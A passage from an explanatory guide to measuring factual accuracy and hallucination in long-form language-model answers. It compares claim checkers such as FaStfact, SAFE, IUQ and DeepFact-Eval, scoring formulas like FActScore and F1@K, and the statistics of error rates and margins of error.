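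Five searches for every claim take time, and many claims don't need them. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lets a model settle the easy claims from memory. As it extracts each claim, the model labels it supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStfact accepts one of the first three labels only if the model gave it a probability above a set threshold, and searches for evidence on the rest of the claims.

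For these claims, FaStfact opens the pages that the search finds. The average page had 7,054 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. Software picks out the parts of the pages that best match the claim, and a model labels the claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence", "not enough evidence" or "unverifiable". The last label removes opinions and unclear claims that the splitter should have left out.

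FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. It used fewer tokens partly because it splits the answer into large chunks instead of single sentences. On a set of answers from several sources, its overall score was 0.780, much closer to the human score of 0.792 than VeriScore's 0.899 or SAFE's 0.960. This score combines the share of supported claims with their number.

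FaStfact's overall score closely matched the human reference because larger errors mostly cancelled out. Its score was 0.155 too high for biographies and 0.115 too low for a set of essays and open-ended questions. Wan and colleagues also report how many of FaStfact's claims people removed, added or revised, which suggests that the annotators worked from its list, so the human reference seems to favor FaStfact.

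A judge that relies on its memory has the same problem that ChatGPT had without passages. The threshold should send most doubtful claims to the search step, but it can't catch a popular misconception that the judge rates as very probable. A tester could estimate how often the judge makes such mistakes by running a sample of the skipped claims through the full search.

### Opening the cited source

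When an answer cites sources, a checker can also ask whether those sources contain what the answer attributes to them. A citation alone is weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In PerplexityAI's biographies, Min and colleagues found citations in 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

The HalluHard judge, which Fan and colleagues built for answers with citations, checks the source and the content separately. Suppose the antibody answer cites the 2011 review by Palmeira and colleagues for its five-year claim. The judge would work through these steps:

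1. It extracts the claim together with its citation.
2. It searches for the review and related evidence. After each search, a model decides whether it has enough and, if not, writes a better query. The limit is again five searches.
3. At each search, it opens up to two web pages and one PDF, then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It gives one verdict on the reference and one on the content. The review exists, so the reference passes. It doesn't say that protection lasts for five years, so the content fails, and the claim counts as a hallucination.

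If the judge can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web freely. It also records technical failures separately, so a page that won't load doesn't count as evidence against a claim.

The HalluHard judge matched the human verdict on content for 88% of roughly 120 claims, compared with 84.9% for OpenAI's web-search model and 81.8% for SAFE. Its lead over SAFE amounts to about seven claims, so it could be partly chance. The HalluHard judge cost about a third as much as OpenAI's model.

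A judge of this kind must be able to open the sources. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. Programming answers cause a different problem. If an answer defines its own function and then uses it, a web search for that function finds nothing, so a claim-by-claim checker would report working code as invented.

### Sources that are old, wrong or in conflict

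A checker can read a whole page and still reach the wrong verdict if the page is out of date. If a health agency changes its advice on when to vaccinate babies, pages written before the change will still support the old advice. A checker should therefore record the date of its evidence. A tester who repeats a measurement a year later should expect some verdicts to change even if the answers haven't.

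Experts can also disagree, for example on whether IgG is the only antibody class to cross the placenta. FaStfact labels such a claim "conflicting evidence" if it finds sources on both sides. Its final score counts that label as non-supported, along with "refuted" and "not enough evidence". Min and colleagues say that FActScore isn't suitable for debatable facts or for sources that often conflict, which is partly why they chose to check biographies against Wikipedia.

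A tester can keep these cases apart by reporting each verdict separately. Suppose that out of 100 claims, a checker finds 80 supported, 8 refuted and 12 without enough evidence. Even if every verdict is right and every supported claim is true, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 8% to 20%. Reporting only that 20% were "unsupported" would hide this range. Wan and colleagues note that evidence can be scarce, behind a paywall or on less reputable sites, so a checker may be unable to get it.

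### SALT: answers that software can calculate

A tester needs neither sources nor a judge for tasks where software can calculate the whole correct answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark made of such tasks, including mathematics, logic, code, translation and finding several items hidden in a long text. Software generates new tasks as needed, so a model can't have memorised them.

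One task is to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose the correct result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model writes (19, 22) and (43, 55). Three of the four numbers and one of the two rows are right. Each number has to match exactly, so −50 would get no credit either. Extra numbers count as errors.

Amit and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's confidence reveals its mistakes. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, then measured how often a correct part had higher confidence than an incorrect one. Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidence identified wrong lines better than wrong individual items. A model's probabilities might therefore help locate the row of a matrix that contains an error, but not the wrong number in that row.

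A method can also look better than it is if the tester pools parts from many answers. Parts of easy answers usually have high confidence and are usually right, while parts of hard answers have low confidence and are often wrong. Confidence then separates right from wrong quite well across the whole set, even if it can't find the one mistake in a particular answer. Amit and colleagues therefore measure how well confidence ranks parts both across all answers and within each answer. Someone reading a single answer needs the ranking within that answer.

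Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate, but their confidence then predicted the remaining errors less well. Amit and colleagues also altered earlier parts of answers and found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. The share of the preceding text that was correct mattered more than whether the part immediately before was correct. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but only up to a point.

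Those results don't transfer directly to prose. Zhao and colleagues inserted errors in the openings of biographies and found almost no effect on the rest, perhaps because one false sentence still leaves most of a biography correct.

The tasks also lack most of what makes ordinary answers hard to check. A matrix has one correct form and divides easily into numbers and rows, whereas a correct explanation of maternal antibodies could be worded in thousands of ways and include different facts. Mistakes in a matrix are calculation errors, while the five-year claim is a false statement about the world that someone has to look up. SALT is therefore a good test of confidence measures and of how errors spread, but it can't be used to estimate how many false statements people read in chatbot answers.

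*UNCLE* (2025) tests answers that are closer to ordinary prose. Its questions ask for a long answer about one subject, such as a person, and list the key points that the answer should cover. Each point has a matching short question with a known correct answer. But the model can word these points in many ways, so a tester needs a way to recognise them in the text. False claims about anything else can also go unnoticed.

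### Comparing an answer with the model's other answers

A tester without good evidence can still ask the model the same question again and compare the answers, which is called consistency-based checking. When a model makes something up, it often makes up something different each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

Suppose the tester collects five more answers to the question about maternal antibodies. All five include the claim that IgG crosses the placenta. One repeats that protection lasts five years, three give a figure in months, and one doesn't mention duration. The simplest score for a claim s is its average support in the m other answers:

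$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

where η(y_j, s) is the probability, according to a small language model trained for this purpose, that answer y_j implies the claim. If these probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, the claim about crossing the placenta scores about 1 and the five-year claim about 0.2. But the true claim that IgA arrives in breast milk would also score 0.2 if only one other answer mentioned it. A low score is therefore a warning, not a verdict.

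Bouchard and colleagues compared this simple score with more complicated methods. One builds a network linking each distinct claim to the answers that contain it, then scores each claim by its position in the network. Another turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and measures how well the replies agree. The tests used ten extra answers per question from each of five models, with Wikipedia as the reference. The figures are AUROC values, where guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the five models, using the best version of each method.

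| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with each other answer | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turn the claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The simple comparison was best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and subject. With five extra answers, which gave nearly all the benefit of ten, it needs six additional model calls. The network needs about 16, and the question method needs about 176 for an answer with 25 claims.

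Questions did badly partly because many have more than one right answer. For example, a model might turn "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers can differ and all be true.

Even the best methods rank a wrong claim above a right one in at least a fifth of pairs. The scores also don't work well as probabilities, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean a claim has a 20% chance of being true. The tests covered science and geography subjects with long Wikipedia articles, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that the methods may perform differently on obscure subjects.

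Dropping low-scoring claims can make an answer more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. That implies the method removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones out of every 100. This may suit someone who needs a short, reliable answer, but it would be a poor way to count errors because more than half of the removed claims were correct.

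### When the model repeats the same invention

Rory Byrne is an engineer and racing car designer. For *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about him five times, and three of the answers described him as an Irish architect. All 11 claims in one of these answers were false, including claims about an invented firm, Baxter Byrne Associates, and an invented building, Arkangel Tower.

Comparing the answers would have caught some of these errors. Six of the 11 claims, including those about the firm and the building, appeared in no other answer. Three of the five answers supported the central claim, that Byrne was an architect, so it looked more reliable than the details built on it. Once a model has written "architect", it tends to continue with details that are plausible for an architect.

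Fan, Duan and Xu therefore question the model about each claim outside the long answer. They call the method interrogative uncertainty quantification, or IUQ. Asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model replied "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The same model then estimates how far each reply contradicts the original answer, from 0 to 1. A claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction:

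$$F = 1 - \frac{0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0}{3} \approx 0.17$$

The 0.5 is for the reply "architect", which doesn't contradict the claim at all. With a 0 there, the faithfulness would be 0.33, still low. Because an early invention can affect what follows, IUQ also carries part of each claim's unfaithfulness forward to the later ones:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

where c_i is the i-th claim in the answer and λ sets how quickly the effect fades. The last step combines this weight with the share of answers that support the claim. As printed in the paper, the formula multiplies the two, so a claim would become more uncertain as more answers repeated it. That is the opposite of what Fan, Duan and Xu describe, and a tester should check the published code before using the equation.

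Averaged over six models, IUQ had an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, against 0.833 for the simple comparison, and 0.740 on LongFact questions, against 0.723. It did no better than a network method on GPT-4o's biographies, and it used about 47% more tokens than that method. Carrying unfaithfulness forward added less than 0.01 on average for the four models on which Fan, Duan and Xu tested it separately, so most of the benefit came from the separate questions.

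This is consistent with Bouchard and colleagues' poor results with questions, because their method only measured whether the replies agreed with each other. A similar measure in the IUQ study also did worse than the simple comparison. IUQ itself also checks the replies against the long answer, and it still counts how many other answers support each claim.

Neither kind of consistency check can catch a false claim that the model repeats every time, in both long and short answers. The model's three separate replies about Byrne's profession were also all wrong, and IUQ flagged the claim only because two of them gave a different wrong answer.

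## Turning verdicts into a score

Once a checker has judged every claim, the tester has to turn hundreds or thousands of verdicts into a few figures. Depending on the formula, the invented IgG paragraph, in which six of the eight claims are supported, can score 0.75, 0.58 or 0.17.

### Factual precision

The IgG paragraph's factual precision is 6/8, or 0.75. FActScore calculates the precision of each answer and takes the average:

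$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{S_i}{S_i+N_i}$$

where Q is the number of questions the model answered, S_i the number of supported claims in answer i, and N_i the number of other claims in it.

A tester can instead pool the claims from all answers and divide the number supported by the total. Suppose a model writes the IgG paragraph and a 40-claim biography with 38 supported claims. The average of the two answers' scores is 85%, but 44 of the 48 claims, or 92%, are supported. Pooling gives more weight to answers with more claims, rather than weighting every question equally as averaging does.

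Either way, the easiest way to raise precision is to write less. If the model had stopped after "IgG is the only antibody class that crosses the placenta", its precision would have been 100%. The results that Min and colleagues published with their software in 2023 show how much a precision score can hide. The last two columns are rough, because they multiply one average by another:

| Model | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Other claims |
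|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 60.8 | about 44 | about 16 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 37.0 | about 26 | about 11 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 17.1 | about 10 | about 8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 50.9 | about 24 | about 27 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same score, but GPT-4's biographies contain far more supported facts. Alpaca scores nine points higher than Vicuna, with biographies a third as long. Vicuna's biographies contain more than twice as many supported facts as Alpaca's, but also more than three times as many unsupported ones.

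### FActScore's length penalty

The FActScore software lowers the score of very short answers. If an answer has n claims and n is below a constant γ, the software multiplies its precision by

$$e^{\,1-\gamma/n}$$

which has the same form as BLEU's penalty for short texts. The constant is 10 unless the tester changes it. The IgG paragraph has eight claims, so its score falls to 0.75 × e^(−0.25), or about 0.58. The one-claim answer falls from 1 to about 0.0001.

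Min and colleagues note that ten claims correspond to about two sentences, which is true of biographies split their way. The IgG paragraph has seven sentences but still loses a fifth of its score to the penalty, because its splitter made only about one claim per sentence. The penalty doesn't apply above ten claims, so it wouldn't change any comparison between typical answers in the table. The definition in the 2023 paper has no penalty, and the software prints the score both with and without it, so testers have to state which one they are quoting.

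### F1@K

The developers of LongFact and SAFE, Jerry Wei and colleagues, proposed a score that keeps rewarding supported claims up to a target number, K. It treats the share of the target that an answer reaches as its recall:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

where P is the precision and S the number of supported claims. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. This way of combining two figures, the harmonic mean, stays low if either figure is low.

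With K at 8, the IgG paragraph's recall and precision are both 6/8, so it scores 0.75. With K at 64, its recall falls to 6/64, or 0.09, and its score falls to 0.17. The paragraph is the same in both cases, so whether it looks good depends largely on the choice of K.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, describe LongFact's K as the median number of claims written by a group of models. They object that this makes the target depend on how much those models write, whereas the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question. If a tester adds several wordy models to the group and recalculates the median, every other model's score can fall. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, add that using a single K for all questions overstates how complete answers to simple questions are and understates it for complex ones.

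A high K also encourages guessing. Until an answer reaches the target, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+N+K}$$

where N is the number of claims without support. One more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the IgG paragraph with K at 64, any claim with better than a one in twelve chance is worth adding. With K at 8, the chance has to be better than three in eight. A developer who tuned a model to this score with a high K would be teaching it to include doubtful details.

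### Recall against a list of facts

F1@K counts supported claims without asking whether they are the ones the reader needs, so it can't replace factual recall measured against a list.

For the question about maternal antibodies, the list might have ten facts. Six are the true claims in the paragraph, so its factual recall is 60%. The four it leaves out are that protection lasts only for the first few months, that babies born before 33 weeks get less of it, that vaccinating the mother during pregnancy gives the baby extra antibodies, and that the baby still needs vaccines of its own.

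Most parents would care more about the four missing facts than about the receptor that carries IgG. Jafari and colleagues have a judge model rate every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for importance to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

and the weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of the list. With α and β both at 1, a fact rated 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 3 and 3 has a weight of 1. If the four missing facts got the higher ratings and the other six the lower ones, the paragraph's recall would fall from 60% to 6/14, or 43%.

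### Who writes the list

Liu and colleagues built lists for 1,096 real questions. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they took facts from popular answers written by people. For the other 649, which users had asked chatbots, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, and kept the claims that passed a web check. They removed questions with too many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

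The program VeriFact also restores conditions that are lost when an answer is split into claims. From one answer, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. When people completed such claims by hand, a quarter of the verdicts changed and the number of supported claims fell sharply, so incomplete claims can inflate precision.

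These are some of the results:

| Model | Precision, chatbot users' questions | Recall, chatbot users' questions | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o's recall is 14 points higher than Qwen's on the chatbot users' questions, but GPT-4o had supplied part of the list. On the Reddit questions, where the list came from people's answers, GPT-4o has no lead. Liu and colleagues warn that recall may be inflated for the four models that contributed. They still conclude that closed models such as GPT-4o tend to have higher recall, but the Reddit results hardly support this.

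The Reddit list combines several people's answers, each with its own examples and digressions, and no single answer would cover them all. The low recall therefore doesn't mean the answers lacked five sixths of what a reader needed.

A list can also count one fact many times. In an example from the same study, someone asks why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied in a single sentence that English is widely spoken but that the country has no official language, which was true until an executive order of March 2025. The answer didn't explain why, yet its precision was 100% and its recall 33.72%. That recall requires a list of at least 86 facts, with at least 29 of them covered. One sentence can't contain 29 different facts, so the list must have repeated a few facts in different words. Without the repeats, the recall would probably have been much lower.

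Jafari and colleagues take their facts from documents instead, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google results for LongFact questions, and they merge near-duplicates. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On LongFact, Gemini made roughly eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o mini made roughly five. The extra claims gave Gemini slightly better recall (44.4% vs. 42.6%) but much worse precision (28.6% vs. 38.6%). The models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

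No model in this study scored above 14.1% precision on biographies, a task on which ChatGPT had scored about 72% in 2023. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the documents retrieved for that question supported it, and those documents yielded an average of 11 facts per biography. Their precision scores therefore measure overlap with a few retrieved pages more than truth. Their general conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall doesn't hold for LongFact, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

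### Matching the list to the answer

Even with a good list, a judge can match facts wrongly. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a program, LongRecall, that shortlists possible matches and then checks each one. They compared it with a single prompt that gives the judge both complete lists of facts, using questions whose answers are lists of names and questions that experts had written in their own fields. To determine which matches were right, they used another judge model, which agreed well with people on a smaller sample.

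| Method | Name lists: matches that were right | Name lists: true matches found | Expert questions: matches that were right | Expert questions: true matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 76% | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 92% | 43% | 40% |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 96% | 52% | 54% |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 91% | 74% | 44% |

The ratio of a method's recall score to the true recall is the share of true matches it found divided by the share of its matches that were right. On name lists, the single prompt would give a score about two and a half times the true recall, partly because the judge often matched a fact on the reference list to itself. On expert questions, LongRecall with Qwen would give about 60% of the true recall. With Gemini, its score would be almost exactly right even though nearly half of its matches were wrong,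 because the false matches and the missed ones cancel. Recall scores are therefore much less reliable for explanatory prose than for lists of names.

### Errors per claim and per answer

A reader may care less about the share of false claims than about the chance that an answer contains any. If each of an answer's n claims has an independent probability p of being false, the answer-level error rate is

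$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This grows quickly with the number of claims:

| False claims | 8 claims per answer | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| 2% | 15% | 33% | 70% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 95% |

Real errors aren't independent. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false. The claim-level error rate is 2%. If the false claims are spread out, one to an answer, they spoil 40 answers. If they come in groups of four, they spoil only 10. The formula's prediction of 33 lies between the two. The exact relationship is

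$$\text{answer-level rate} = \frac{\text{claim-level rate}\times\text{claims per answer}}{\text{false claims per spoiled answer}}$$

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives a small example of errors clustering in answers about supplied documents, where an error was a departure from the documents. ChatGPT and Gemini each made errors in 40% of their answers, but ChatGPT's faulty answers averaged 1.5 errors and Gemini's averaged four, so Gemini made more than twice as many errors per answer. Correcting Gemini's answers would therefore take much more work, although the two models would be equally good for someone who discards any answer with an error.

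### OpenAI's two rates

OpenAI published both rates for GPT-5 on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. OpenAI's chart also gives the average number of correct claims per answer:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
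| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5-thinking's answers had almost as many correct claims as o3's, so its lower error rate didn't come from saying much less. But GPT-5-main wrote fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so part of its improvement may come from shorter answers.

In the first row, about 5% of GPT-5-thinking's answers contain a major error. The share with any error could be higher, because the answer-level rate leaves out minor errors, which the claim-level rate includes. With 7.2 correct claims and a 4.5% claim-level error rate, an answer has about 7.5 claims, so 100 answers contain about 34 wrong ones. That share could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 34%. If the errors were independent, it would be about 29%.

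The GPT-5.2 card also gave both rates, according to Aigazine. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, 1.5% of claims were wrong and 8.8% of answers had a major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 0.8% and 5.8%. The answer-level rates are six or seven times the claim-level ones, but the highest ratio in the GPT-5 card was less than two. If GPT-5.2's answers had 7.5 claims each, 100 answers would contain only six wrong claims, and nearly all six would have to be major errors in different answers. Longer answers are a more likely explanation for the higher ratios, but a reader can't confirm this without the number of claims per answer.

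In the GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI wrote that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Taken literally, this means at most 81% of the older model's claims were correct, since 1.23 times any higher rate would exceed 100%. That is possible, because the test used conversations in which users had flagged errors, but OpenAI could also have loosely meant 23% fewer errors. Thezvi also points out that GPT-5.5 makes many more claims, which raises the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim.

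### Serious errors and trivial ones

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so calling IgG the largest antibody molecule costs the paragraph as much as telling a parent that protection lasts five years. A tester can give each claim a weight w_i for the harm it could do if false, and calculate

$$\text{weighted error rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where e_i is 1 for a false claim and 0 for any other. If the claim about the length of protection has a weight of 5 and the other seven a weight of 1, the paragraph's error rate rises from 25% to 6/12, or 50%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the tester should fix them before seeing the answers and report the unweighted rate as well.

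Separating contradicted claims from those that merely lack support requires less judgement. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports claim-level and answer-level hallucination rates for systems that search legal documents before they answer. It also reports a strict version of each rate, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence. The choice of rate can change which of two models ranks better. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 often had slightly lower overall rates than GPT-5, but GPT-5 consistently had lower strict rates.

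A strict rate still doesn't measure harm. The evidence contradicts both false claims in the IgG paragraph, but one is far more dangerous than the other. An invented drug dose could be dangerous even if no document contradicts it.

### Abstentions

FActScore leaves out questions that the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues also published figures that include them, in which an abstention adds nothing to the supported share:

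| Model | Supported, answered questions only | Supported, all questions | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 64.9% | 9.3% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT halves when abstentions count as failures. But counting them that way is also unfair, because declining to write about an obscure person is better than inventing a life story. Testers should report abstentions separately.

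Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly (22% and 24%), but OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and o4-mini 75%.

The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise abstentions. The FActScore software doesn't detect them by default, so it may split a refusal into claims and score it as a short biography. In a long answer, a model can also abstain on a single point, for example by writing that it isn't sure how long the mother's antibodies last. This leaves precision unchanged and lowers recall, which is fair because the parent is missing a fact but hasn't been misled.

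### Margins of error

Because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together, the calculation has to treat the answer as the unit. If answer i has n_i claims, of which e_i are false, and p̂ is the pooled claim-level error rate, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\bar n}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left(e_i-\hat p\,n_i\right)^2}{Q(Q-1)}}$$

where n̄ is the average number of claims per answer and Q the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

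In the example with 40 false claims in 100 answers, treating all claims as independent gives a rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. If the false claims come four to an answer, the correct margin is 1.2 points. If no answer contains more than one, the correct margin is 0.5 points.

For scores such as F1@K, which have no simple formula for a confidence interval, a tester can use the bootstrap. Software draws 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The software has to draw whole answers with all their claims, or whole conversations if the test includes follow-up questions. When two models answer the same questions, it should draw questions and calculate the difference between the models' scores each time, which cancels out much of the variation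 in question difficulty.

Testers need many answers to estimate precisely how often an answer contains an error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found errors in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about documents. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 20% to 64% for ChatGPT and from about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM, so the threefold difference could easily be chance. Even if a tester finds no errors in 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

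### What to publish

Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the average number of claims next to FActScore. Others need a few more figures to compare a result with their own. The table gives them for an invented study with the same 40 false claims, in groups of four:

| Figure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Questions, abstentions and answers | 110 questions, 10 abstentions, 100 answers |
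| Claims per answer, with the splitting method | 20 |
| Verdicts | 94% supported, 2% refuted, 4% without enough evidence |
| Margin of error, with the unit of grouping | Refuted claims: 0.8% to 3.2%, grouped by answer |
| Answers with at least one refuted claim | 10%, with four refuted claims in each |
| Answers with a serious error, by criteria set beforehand | 3% |
| Factual recall, with the source of the list | 60%, lists by two midwives |
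| Details of the formula | Claims pooled, no length penalty, no K |

If the tester also publishes the verdict on each claim, other people can recalculate the score with their own weights or their own K.

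## Testing the measuring method itself

The margin of error in the hypothetical study, 0.8% to 3.2%, accounts for chance in which questions the tester asked, but not for wrong verdicts. A checker that wrongly rejects one true claim in twenty would add nearly five percentage points to the measured error rate, which is more than the width of that range.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 50 of them (5%) are false. The checker catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones. On average, it flags 40 false claims and 47.5 true ones. The measured error rate is therefore 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged claims are true.

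If p is the true error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the reported rate r is

$$r = c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

In the example, the formula gives (8.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

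The same checker does worse as models get better, because there are fewer false claims to catch and more true ones to flag by mistake:

| True error rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |

At a true error rate of 20%, the missed errors and false alarms cancel out. A developer who halved a model's true error rate from 2% to 1% would see the reported rate fall by less than one percentage point.

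The correction also becomes unreliable when the true error rate is low. If the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 5% when it is really 4%, a true error rate of 20% comes out as 18.9%, which is close enough, but a true rate of 2% comes out as 0.7%, and a true rate of 0.5% comes out negative.

A very low reported error rate means the checker raised few false alarms. OpenAI's checker flagged errors in 0.7% of the claims about concepts that GPT-5-thinking made with search on, so its false-alarm rate on those claims can't have been much above 0.7%. But the figure doesn't show what share of the false claims the checker caught. If it caught only half, the true error rate could be as high as 1.4%.

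### When experts are the standard

To estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, a tester needs claims whose correct verdicts are known. These verdicts usually come from people, who also make mistakes. When SAFE's developers examined disagreements between their program and crowd workers, they sided with the program in most cases, but crowd workers aren't experts.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on reports that models with web search had written about research questions. The experts were PhD-level specialists who had published in the field. Each proposed six questions, picked the three reports they felt most confident about, and checked 40 sentences per report. A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers, and the experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full.

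Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, because the researchers had made 120 of the 143 hidden claims by planting an error in a real sentence. If each verdict is treated as either supported or unsupported, the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts audit a program's verdicts instead of starting from scratch. When a verdict differed from the current label, the expert reviewed the program's evidence and changed the label only if that evidence was stronger. Over three rounds with increasingly capable programs, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%.

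In the first of these rounds, the program alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the experts and the program did better together than either did separately. The experts adopted a correct verdict from the program on 22.4% of the claims and abandoned a correct verdict for the program's wrong one on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both were wrong, and the label stayed wrong. An audit of disagreements can't find such errors until a better program is available.

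The study has no comparison group of experts who simply looked at the claims a second time, so part of the gain may come from the extra look. The audits took 34.5% of the experts' time on the test set, and the original labelling took the rest.

### How the automated checkers did

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. They compared it with older checkers on 621 sentences, using GPT-4.1 as the judge model throughout. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 39% of the sentences were unsupported according to the final labels, which makes it possible to work out the last two columns:

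| Checker | Accuracy | Share of sentences flagged | Would report if 5% were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 68% | 64% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 67% | 60% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 9% | 2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 37% | 15% |

A checker that accepted every sentence would have scored about 61%, higher than VeriScore, SAFE or FIRE. These three rely mostly on search snippets and often rejected true sentences because no snippet stated them outright. GPT-Researcher, a report-writing program that the researchers adapted to check reports, erred the other way and accepted almost every sentence. On the same sentences, one checker would have reported an error rate of 67% and another 9%.

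The last column assumes that each checker's catch and false-alarm rates would stay the same in a more accurate set of reports. Even DeepFact-Eval would then report three times the true error rate. It also costs $1.16 per claim, or about $23 for an answer with 20 claims. Checking related claims in groups of five lowers the cost to $0.30 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 77.9%.

The comparison favors DeepFact-Eval somewhat. Two of the three programs the experts audited were versions of it, so its arguments helped shape the labels that Huang and colleagues used to score it. They acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to how the programs involved behave. The hidden claims don't have this problem, because their answers were fixed in advance, and no rival scored higher than DeepFact-Eval on those either.

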